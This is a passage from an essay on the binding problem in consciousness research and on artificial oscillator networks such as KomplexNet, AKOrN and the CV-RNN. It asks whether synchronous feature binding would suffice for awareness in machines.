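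Hoel wants to build AI systems that are as unlikely as possible to be conscious. He suggests that researchers try to show that purely feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, cannot meet even the minimal conditions for phenomenal binding.

The claim that networks lack phenomenal binding would need a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from the claim that combining information fails to explain phenomenal binding. Nobody can yet explain phenomenal binding in the brain either, though brains apparently have it, so if the lack of an explanation were evidence against phenomenal binding in networks, it would also be evidence against it in people.

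### Conscious before bound

Most of these objections are compatible with the brain binding features before it produces an experience. Zeki and Bartels (1999) reverse that order in *Toward a theory of visual consciousness*. They propose that a separate microconsciousness arises at each stage, or "node", of the systems that process different features, and that any binding comes later.

They relied partly on timing. Nodes finish processing at different times, and people perceive two features at the same time only if the same node processes both. *Quantized visual awareness* gives the gaps between colour, orientation and motion as 30 to 40 milliseconds each, and describes how they lead people to pair features wrongly. If people become aware of colour 35 milliseconds sooner than motion, and a red patch moving up suddenly turns green and moves down, they should see green moving up for 35 milliseconds.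 *Quantized visual awareness* also mentions patients who lose their experience of colour but not of motion, or the reverse.

If Zeki and Bartels are right, the brain binds only features that the person is already conscious of, so binding explains why experience is unified, but not why anything is experienced. Binding might then always indicate awareness without producing it, so even a perfect correlation between the two, which nobody has found, wouldn't show that binding makes anyone conscious.

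The microconsciousness view doesn't solve the hard problem either. We could ask why a node's activity should come with an experience of red, just as Chalmers asked why binding should come with experience. The view also leaves open how microconsciousnesses combine, which Zeki and Bartels called a "grand problem". Engel and colleagues thought synchrony might be the answer. In *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, Moutoussis (2012) discusses his and Zeki's bolder proposal that consciousness involves no binding at all, and that experiences go together simply because they occur at the same time.

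That idea seems to recreate the original binding problem, because a red square beside a green circle would produce the same four simultaneous experiences as a green square beside a red circle. Each experience would also have to include a location to distinguish the two scenes, but an experience of red in a particular place already joins two features.

Some features may also be impossible to experience alone. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that nobody can be conscious of a shape without some surface property such as colour. It is hard to imagine seeing a square with no colour, not even grey. But the paper allows that people can be conscious of a diffuse colour without any shape, so microconsciousness may work for colour and not for shape.

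The most serious evidence against Zeki and Bartels comes from cases in which a later stimulus changes how people see an earlier one. Michel and Doerig describe one such case in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*. When a green disc replaces a red one after 20 milliseconds, people report a single yellow disc and no red or green, although they easily see the red disc when it appears alone for the same length of time. The brain had apparently represented the red without making anyone conscious of it. But perhaps the colour node hadn't finished processing the red when the green arrived.

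That excuse is harder to make for longer delays. In another experiment, people watched a moving stream of vertical bars, one of which had a slight sideways break in the middle. They could tell the direction of the break about 75% of the time. When a second, opposite break appeared later in the stream, they saw only a blend of the two and could identify the direction of each break only 50% of the time, which is chance. This happened at delays of up to 290 milliseconds for everyone, and up to 450 milliseconds for half of the observers. It happened even when the experimenters told them where the breaks were.

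Perhaps people were briefly conscious of the first break and then lost it before they could report it. Michel and Doerig answer that this would make reports so unreliable that it would also undermine the evidence for theories like Zeki and Bartels's. That seems right, because the timing experiments depend on people reporting which features they saw together. One can't trust those reports while dismissing reports about the first break.

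### Can binding suffice without explaining?

The best reply to Chalmers may be to accept his point but deny that it bears on whether binding suffices for awareness. A condition can suffice for something without explaining it. People knew that willow bark eased pain long before anyone could say why. If it is a law of nature that synchronous binding brings awareness, then such binding suffices for awareness, however mysterious the law is.

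Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, largely agrees. He writes that researchers may be able to isolate the basis of consciousness in the brain without solving the hard problem. He reconstructs their reasoning like this:

1. People are conscious of information when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour.
2. Experiments show that information is available in this way when a certain neural process occurs.
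3. So people are conscious of information when that process occurs.

No experiment tests the premise that links availability with consciousness. That premise comes from people's knowledge of their own experience and from judgments about what counts as conscious. Chalmers considers this reasonable and unavoidable, but it means the experiments support the conclusion only where the neural process and availability occur together. His extreme example of the process without availability is 40 Hz oscillations in a test tube, which he thinks would almost certainly not produce consciousness.

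So this reply could justify saying that a certain kind of synchronous binding suffices for awareness in a normal waking brain, if the experiments supported that. It gives little support to the claim that synchronous binding suffices anywhere it occurs. An explanation would help us assess that broader claim, because if we knew why synchrony brought awareness, we would have a much better idea of which other properties of the brain awareness depends on.

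### Could the gap close?

Engel and colleagues replied to Kurthen that they had claimed only that synchrony was one necessary component, so they didn't have to show that it explained everything. They also mentioned Ludwig Wittgenstein's private-language argument, which some philosophers have used to doubt that there are mental facts only one person could ever know. If experience has no strictly private properties, a good enough account of what it does in a person's mental life might leave nothing out.

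Kurthen himself gave the most interesting reply. In a 1998 paper, he and his colleagues had argued that explanatory gaps rest on intuitions about subjective experience, and that these intuitions come largely from prescientific ways of talking. As science develops, people may change their minds about what needs explaining. On this view, the contrast between genes and experience reflects our present concepts, and in a century the complaint about experience might seem as confused as the complaint about genes.

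That could happen, which is a good reason not to treat the gap as permanent. But this is a prediction about what people will find puzzling, and people can stop being puzzled by something without understanding it. The prediction also gives no special support to binding, since our intuitions might change in favour of some other account of consciousness.

A more ambitious reply is that experience and the brain process are the same thing. Water is H2O, so it makes no sense to ask why H2O gives rise to water. If the experience of a red square is certain neurons firing in step, it makes no more sense to ask why the firing gives rise to the experience. They seem like two things only because we know the experience by having it and the firing by measuring it. Being able to imagine synchrony without experience doesn't refute this reply, because people who knew no chemistry could imagine water without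 H2O.

Judging by his gene example, Chalmers might respond that we accept that DNA is the material of genes because we can see how it does everything genes do, and that nothing comparable shows that synchrony is experience. An identity theorist could answer that evidence for an identity can be indirect, such as a perfect correlation together with the lack of a simpler theory.

But this makes the reply depend on the experiments again, and it requires stronger results from them than a claim of sufficiency does. If the experience is the synchrony, neither can occur without the other. Yet the viewers in Revonsuo's stereogram experiment went on seeing the shape without any extra gamma activity. If their experience is identical with anything in the brain, a better candidate is whatever stable state the synchrony helped to build. Revonsuo recalls that biologists once disagreed about whether respiration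 takes place in the lungs, the blood or the individual cell, before settling on the cell. Experience could likewise be a brain process even if synchrony is the wrong level to look at.

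## What would an artificial binding network still lack?

Researchers still disagree about whether brains bind features by synchrony, but engineers can build networks that do. These networks help us assess the claim that synchronous binding suffices for consciousness, because they can have the binding without most of a brain's other properties. If a network's synchrony is as genuine as the synchrony between neurons, what the network would still lack depends on the theory, and engineers could add some of what is missing.

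### Four units and one equation

Many binding networks use a version of the Kuramoto model, which describes how oscillators that influence each other fall into step:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the phase of unit i, ω_i is the frequency at which it would oscillate alone, and K_ij is the strength of unit j's influence on it. A positive K pulls unit i's phase towards unit j's, and a negative K pushes it away.

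Take four units, for red, square, green and circle, that all have the same frequency. Set K to +1 between units for the same object and to −1 between units for different objects. Because the frequencies are equal, we can measure every phase relative to the shared rhythm and drop ω from the equation. For the square unit, this leaves:

dθ_square/dt = sin(θ_red − θ_square) − sin(θ_green − θ_square) − sin(θ_circle − θ_square)

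Suppose red starts at 0 degrees, square at 40, green at 160 and circle at 200. The three terms for the square unit are then about −0.64, −0.87 and −0.34, so its phase falls. The red unit's terms add up to about +0.64, so its phase rises toward the square's. Any two units influence each other equally and in opposite directions, so the average of the four phases stays at 100 degrees. Red and square end up together at 10 degrees, and green and circle at 190.

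The order parameter R is now 1 within each pair and 0 across all four units. Almost any other starting point leads to the same arrangement. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) proves that a broad class of these models has an "energy" that never rises if all the units have the same frequency. In this example, the energy is the sum of −K cos(θ_j − θ_i) over the six pairs of units. It starts at about −4.85 and falls to −6, the lowest possible value. If all four units were exactly in step, the energy would be +2. They would stay in step if undisturbed, but the slightest disturbance would end that state.

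The network has bound red to square and green to circle because its couplings already linked red with square. If shown a green square, it would still synchronize red with square, so this is more like overlearned binding than ad hoc binding. To bind new combinations, a network needs couplings that depend on the scene, or units that respond to features at particular places. Shadlen and Movshon's point that synchrony only signals the result of binding applies here too, since whatever sets the couplings does much of the binding.

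The network also does nothing with the objects it has bound. Its equations would be the same if the two objects swapped labels, so they cannot give the red square priority over the green circle. The phases affect nothing outside the four units.

Whether the network has a memory is less obvious. The equation has no term for input, so the phases would persist as long as the couplings did. But if the couplings changed to fit the next scene, the phases would change with them, leaving no record of the red square. Fanaskov and Oseledets treat the states such networks settle into as stored memories, which the network can recall from a partial cue. That is closer to long-term memory, because the couplings store the pattern even when it is not in use. Working memory has to hold the last scene while the network processes the next one.

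This simple scheme also has limited capacity. Three objects that repel each other equally settle 120 degrees apart in phase. With four, the energy is lowest whenever the objects' arrows cancel out, which includes the case where two objects share one phase and the other two share the opposite phase. The network could settle in that state and fail to distinguish the objects within each pair.

### KomplexNet

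The network that Muzellec and colleagues built, KomplexNet, classifies images of handwritten digits. The activity of each unit is a complex number, which has a size and an angle. The size represents how strongly a feature is present, and the angle is a phase that represents which object the feature belongs to. At each step, a unit's phase θ in the first layer changes by:

η Σ_k (r_k − ε) sin(θ_k − θ) tanh(a_k)

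This is the Kuramoto equation with a few additions. The network learns the couplings r_k, and ε pushes all the phases apart slightly. The term tanh(a_k) gives more influence to units with a larger activity a_k, and η sets the step size. Training starts with couplings that favour nearby units, so neighbouring strokes tend to synchronise.

KomplexNet had to name both digits in an image. After 15 steps, the phases for the two digits had settled almost opposite each other, as in the four-unit example. The phase was only a temporary label, because two 9s in different images could have different phases.

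Later layers respond more strongly to inputs that are in phase. If two inputs of size 1 reach a unit through connections of weight 1, their combined effect before the network rescales it is 2 when they are in phase and 1 when their phases are opposite. This is one way a receiving unit could use synchrony, although it doesn't show that neurons do the same.

Muzellec and colleagues also made a comparison that is very hard to make in a brain. They trained a similar network with random phases, and KomplexNet recognised digits better. On overlapping or noisy digits, KomplexNet was also 10 to 15% more accurate than a network that used ordinary numbers without phases. This is good evidence that the phases helped. But KomplexNet learned to synchronise from masks that marked which pixels belonged to which digit, so it was given the correct groupings during training.

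After training on two digits, KomplexNet could form a third group when it saw three. Its accuracy fell quickly with more digits, though more slowly than that of the comparison networks. The training penalty for failing to keep digits apart has the same weakness as the four-unit scheme, since it is zero whenever the groups' average arrows cancel. Four digits could therefore share two phases without any penalty.

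KomplexNet has no selection, because it has to classify every digit, but it does have a little memory. The researchers tested it on videos in which two digits moved toward each other, overlapped and separated again, with only one phase update per frame. Around the moment of greatest overlap, KomplexNet did better on the video than when it processed each frame separately, apparently because the phases from earlier frames helped it distinguish the digits. But the digits were always in view, so this doesn't show that KomplexNet could retain information about one that had disappeared.

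### Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons

Most early binding networks worked only on simple images. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built one, called AKOrN, that works on photographs. Each unit is an arrow x_i of length one that can point in several dimensions, where an ordinary phase is an arrow in only two. Its update has two parts:

Δx_i = Ω_i x_i + Proj(c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j)

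x_i ← (x_i + γΔx_i), rescaled to length one

Ω_i makes the arrow rotate at its own rate, c_i is the input from the image, and J_ij is the influence of unit j. Proj keeps only the part of the push that turns the arrow, and γ sets the step size. In one version, the couplings depend on the units' current states, so the network can link different features in different scenes.

Miyato and colleagues trained AKOrN without telling it where the objects were, then checked how well its groups matched objects that people had outlined. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, the average overlap was 52.0%, compared with 47.2% for DINO, a widely used image model also trained without labels. On COCO, a harder set, AKOrN scored 31.3%, below the 35.0% of the best model in the comparison.

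AKOrN also solved every Sudoku test puzzle that resembled its training puzzles, and 89.5% of harder ones with fewer digits filled in. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, solved 5.2% of the harder puzzles. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (August 2026) still describes AKOrN as a strong model for reasoning tasks.

The researchers got part of the Sudoku result by running each puzzle from 4,096 random starting states and keeping the answer with the lowest energy. This is a kind of selection, but the researchers did it themselves, and they selected among complete answers rather than bound objects. AKOrN also uses self-attention to calculate how much its units influence each other, but this doesn't make one object prevail over the others.

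Miyato and colleagues expect AKOrN to do badly on memory tasks. Because every arrow has the same length, a single unit can't represent whether a feature is present or absent. In its standard form, AKOrN also receives its input again at every update, so it never has to retain a puzzle after the input is removed.

### A spiking network with a gating rhythm

Dan and Wu (2026), in *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism*, gave rhythm a different job. Their network, S²-Net, pairs each spiking unit with an oscillator. The oscillators follow a Kuramoto equation with two additions: the input pulls on each phase, and connected oscillators tend towards a certain lag instead of perfect agreement. Each oscillator then opens and closes a gate g on its spiking unit:

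U(t) = (1 − g) U(t − 1) + g V(t)

U is the unit's internal voltage, and V is the voltage it would have after taking in new signals. The voltage stays at U when g is 0 and becomes V when g is 1. If U is 0.8, V is 0.4 and g is 0.25, the result is 0.7.

In a simulation with two squares of different brightness, R rose to nearly 1 within each square and fell to nearly 0 across both. The squares' gates opened in turn, so the units for one square fired while those for the other were mostly silent. Dan and Wu compare this to the rhythms of attention in the brain, but taking turns doesn't select either square for further processing. The network would be selecting a square if it could keep that square's gate open longer because the square mattered to its task.

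S²-Net has more memory than the four-unit network. Freezing the voltage preserves information until the gate opens again, and the network can recognise a digit with 96.94% accuracy from 784 pixels that arrive one at a time in scrambled order. It also recognised spoken commands with 94.58% accuracy, slightly better than the 94.47% of the best earlier spiking network in the comparison. From brain scans, it identified which condition people were in during a working-memory experiment with 88.72% accuracy, but that experiment tested the people's working memory, not the network's. S²-Net only classified its inputs in these tests, so it didn't control any actions.

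### Networks that select, remember and act

The CV-RNN is the network that comes closest to combining binding, selection and memory. *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony* (Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues, 2024) first tests it on a task much like telling a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle. The network was given two images of two objects and had to classify whether the objects had swapped colours or orientations. An early layer recorded each feature's location, but a later layer pooled the features and discarded their locations. When the objects changed places, a version without phases was right 45% of the time, not much better than guessing among three answers. The version with phases solved the task perfectly.

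The network then processed short videos of 11 moving objects that changed colour and shape. The target started in a red square, and the network had to determine whether the target or one of the ten distractors reached a blue square by the end. The network gave the target a different phase from the distractors and kept that phase on the target through most of the video. When the network made a mistake, that phase had typically jumped from one object to another.

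The 50 people who took the test were 92% accurate when colour and shape both changed. The CV-RNN came close to human accuracy even with colours that hadn't appeared in training, while the other networks did little better than chance. The CV-RNN also tended to make mistakes on the same videos as people.

This network selects one object and keeps track of it while its appearance changes, which is more than KomplexNet or AKOrN does. The phases also affect which signals get through, because they feed a circuit that can inhibit distractors. That is quite similar to Engel and colleagues' idea of synchrony as a gate. But the network only uses the target to answer yes or no. People who keep track of a red square can also reach for it, describe it or remember it later.

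Other oscillator networks do control actions. *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) describes small networks of oscillators that learn to navigate mazes. An agent reads its next move from the phases and strengths of its oscillators, choosing the move with the strongest output. Letting the agents replay and vary past experience between attempts raised their success rate by 45.5 percentage points. Trappe calls these periods "sleep" but says the term describes a way of controlling the network, so being in "wake" mode doesn't imply that an agent is conscious. The experiments tested recall and planning, not whether the agents paired colours with shapes.

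The Continuous Thought Machine can use synchrony for selection, memory and control. In *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), Darlow, Regan and colleagues record each unit's activity over a series of internal steps and measure how closely pairs of units rise and fall together. The measure multiplies two units' activities at each step and adds up the products, giving more weight to recent steps (*Continuous Memory Machines*, 2026). If both units had activities of 1, −1 and 1 over three steps, they would score 3 before weighting, or −3 if one unit's pattern were reversed in sign.

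In the version that classifies images, these scores determine where the network looks next. According to *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), they are the only way its internal state can influence what it takes from the image. Another version was given up to four handwritten digits, one at a time, and then had to add or subtract the ones it was told to use. It was more than 96% accurate on the hardest problems it had trained for, even though the digits were no longer in the recent activity that its units could draw on. A third version, without the attention mechanism, learned to balance a pole, swing a jointed arm and move between rooms.

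The Continuous Thought Machine shows that selection and memory can depend on synchrony without feature binding. It isn't a binding network in the sense used here, because it doesn't give the features of one object a shared phase. An engineer who adds selection and memory to a binding network is therefore adding something new, not just strengthening the binding.

The main texts of the papers on KomplexNet, AKOrN, S²-Net and the CV-RNN contain no claim that the networks are conscious. In *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, Singer, a leading synchrony theorist, and Effenberger (2025) found that their networks of oscillating units learned digit recognition faster, and coped better with noise, than networks whose units didn't oscillate. But they set aside the question of how conscious experience arises, and wrote that the brain is the only known material system that produces it.

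### What each theory would require

Here is how a network that only binds features, such as the four-unit network, compares with one that can also select an object and hold it in working memory.

| Theory | Requirement besides binding | Bare binding network | With selection and working memory | Can engineers build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch, 1990 | Attention selects the object and working memory holds it | No | Yes | Yes |
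| Crick and Koch, 2003 | A winning coalition that lasts and affects associations and plans | No | Partly | Yes, but the cells they favoured are in the cortex |
| Engel and colleagues | Synchrony gives the object access to a large process that guides behaviour | No | Partly | Yes |
| Llinás | Loops between thalamus and cortex provide a shared context | No | No | Only if an artificial loop counts |
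| Newman and Grace | A slower gate links objects into an episode | No | Partly | Yes, though in the brain it depends on structures below the cortex |
| Singer | Widespread synchrony, one coherent whole and complex background activity | No | Not necessarily | Probably, if artificial systems can replace those that keep the cortex working |
| Prinz | A representation from one viewpoint is available to working memory | No | Perhaps | Only if working memory needn't be a brain system |
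| Hunt and Schooler | The parts already have some experience and share a resonance | Yes, if panpsychism is true | Yes, if panpsychism is true | Nothing further to build |

Most of the theories in the table don't claim that their requirements are sufficient for consciousness, so a "yes" doesn't always mean that the theory implies the network is conscious. Prinz's theory and Hunt and Schooler's come closest to implying that some artificial network is conscious.

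On Prinz's theory, much depends on what counts as working memory. If it is any limited store that makes information available for a wide range of uses, an engineer could build one. The CV-RNN would probably still lack one, because the label on its target is available for only one decision. But Prinz's own definition refers to brain systems, so taken literally it excludes every artificial network. Applying the theory to machines requires a definition that mentions neither brains nor consciousness. Prinz's requirement of gamma synchrony is easier to meet, since an engineer could make a network's cycle last 25 milliseconds.

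On Crick and Koch's 2003 account, a network needs more than a winning coalition and a place to store it, because a coalition's activity gets its meaning from its wider effects on associations and plans. A network that only answers yes or no has very few such effects. Engineers could add associations, predictions and possible actions, but Crick and Koch didn't say how many would be enough.

Singer's requirement of widespread synchrony is hard to apply to a small network. If "widespread" means that a large share of the system takes part, the four units easily qualify. If it means that many specialised systems take part, as in a brain, most binding networks fail because they have few such systems to connect. The second reading better fits Singer's account, in which synchrony brings together widely distributed information. Engineers can probably provide the complex background activity he also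 required. In Singer and Effenberger's networks, synchrony across the whole network declined during training and the activity became more varied. Trappe, by contrast, had to prevent learning from pushing all the oscillators into step.

Llinás's theory has the clearest tie to anatomy. On one reading, consciousness depends on a second loop giving the fragments of an experience a shared context, which an artificial loop could also do. On another, the loop has to consist of an actual thalamus and cortex. Experiments on people and animals can't easily distinguish these readings, because any subject with the natural loop has both the function and the tissue. The same ambiguity affects any theory that names a part of the brain without saying what that part contributes.

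Resonance theory leads to a different verdict because Hunt and Schooler don't require selection, memory or action. The four units share a frequency, so if panpsychism is true and the coupling is strong enough, they may already form a small combined consciousness. Working memory wouldn't make the network conscious, though it might change what the network was conscious of. The binding wouldn't matter either, since four units all in step would share a resonance just as well. But if electromagnetic fields are the main seat of consciousness, as Hunt and his colleagues later suggested, the verdict might also depend on the fields the network's hardware produced.

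### Sufficient in a brain, or anywhere?

Suppose experimenters found that people were aware of an object every time their brains bound its features by synchrony. It would still not follow that a network that bound features in the same way was aware of them. Let S stand for synchronous binding, B for the rest of a working brain, and A for awareness. The experiments would support this claim:

If S and B, then A.

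The claim needed for artificial networks is stronger:

If S, then A.

Experiments on awake people can't establish the stronger claim, because B is present on every trial. When Melloni and colleagues compared seen and unseen words, everyone had a working thalamus and memory, years of reading practice, and a brain already in a conscious state. The comparison can reveal only what differs between the two kinds of trial, so it would miss any shared condition that awareness requires.

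For the same reason, calling synchrony a neural correlate of consciousness wouldn't settle what a network needs to be conscious. Experimenters usually find such correlates by looking for what changes with consciousness while the rest of the brain keeps working. An engineer who copied only what changed might leave out other processes that consciousness also depends on.

A defender could reply that the rest of the brain may only keep the synchrony going. For example, neurons need oxygen to fire in step, but an artificial network with its own power supply doesn't. If everything in B only sustains synchrony, a network that already has the synchrony can do without B.

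Some of B surely is like this, but the strong gamma activity in anaesthetised patients and monkeys is a reason to doubt that all of it is. Nobody showed that this activity was binding features, so a defender can still say that synchronous binding had stopped. To test that reply, researchers would have to disable selection, working memory and the loops through the thalamus one at a time in a brain where synchronous binding continued.

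Such a test could show which functions a brain needs for awareness, but not whether those functions would be enough in a machine. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on what a system does would expect a network with all the right functions to be conscious, while someone who thinks it depends on living tissue or particular physical fields would not. Both could accept every result from the brain experiments, because a brain has the functions, the tissue and the fields together.

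The network's behaviour may not be much evidence of consciousness either. KomplexNet can name the two digits it is shown, but its training to name digits is enough to explain that. We accept people's reports as evidence of what they see partly because we already take people to be conscious, and we can't assume that of an artificial network when we are asking whether it is conscious.
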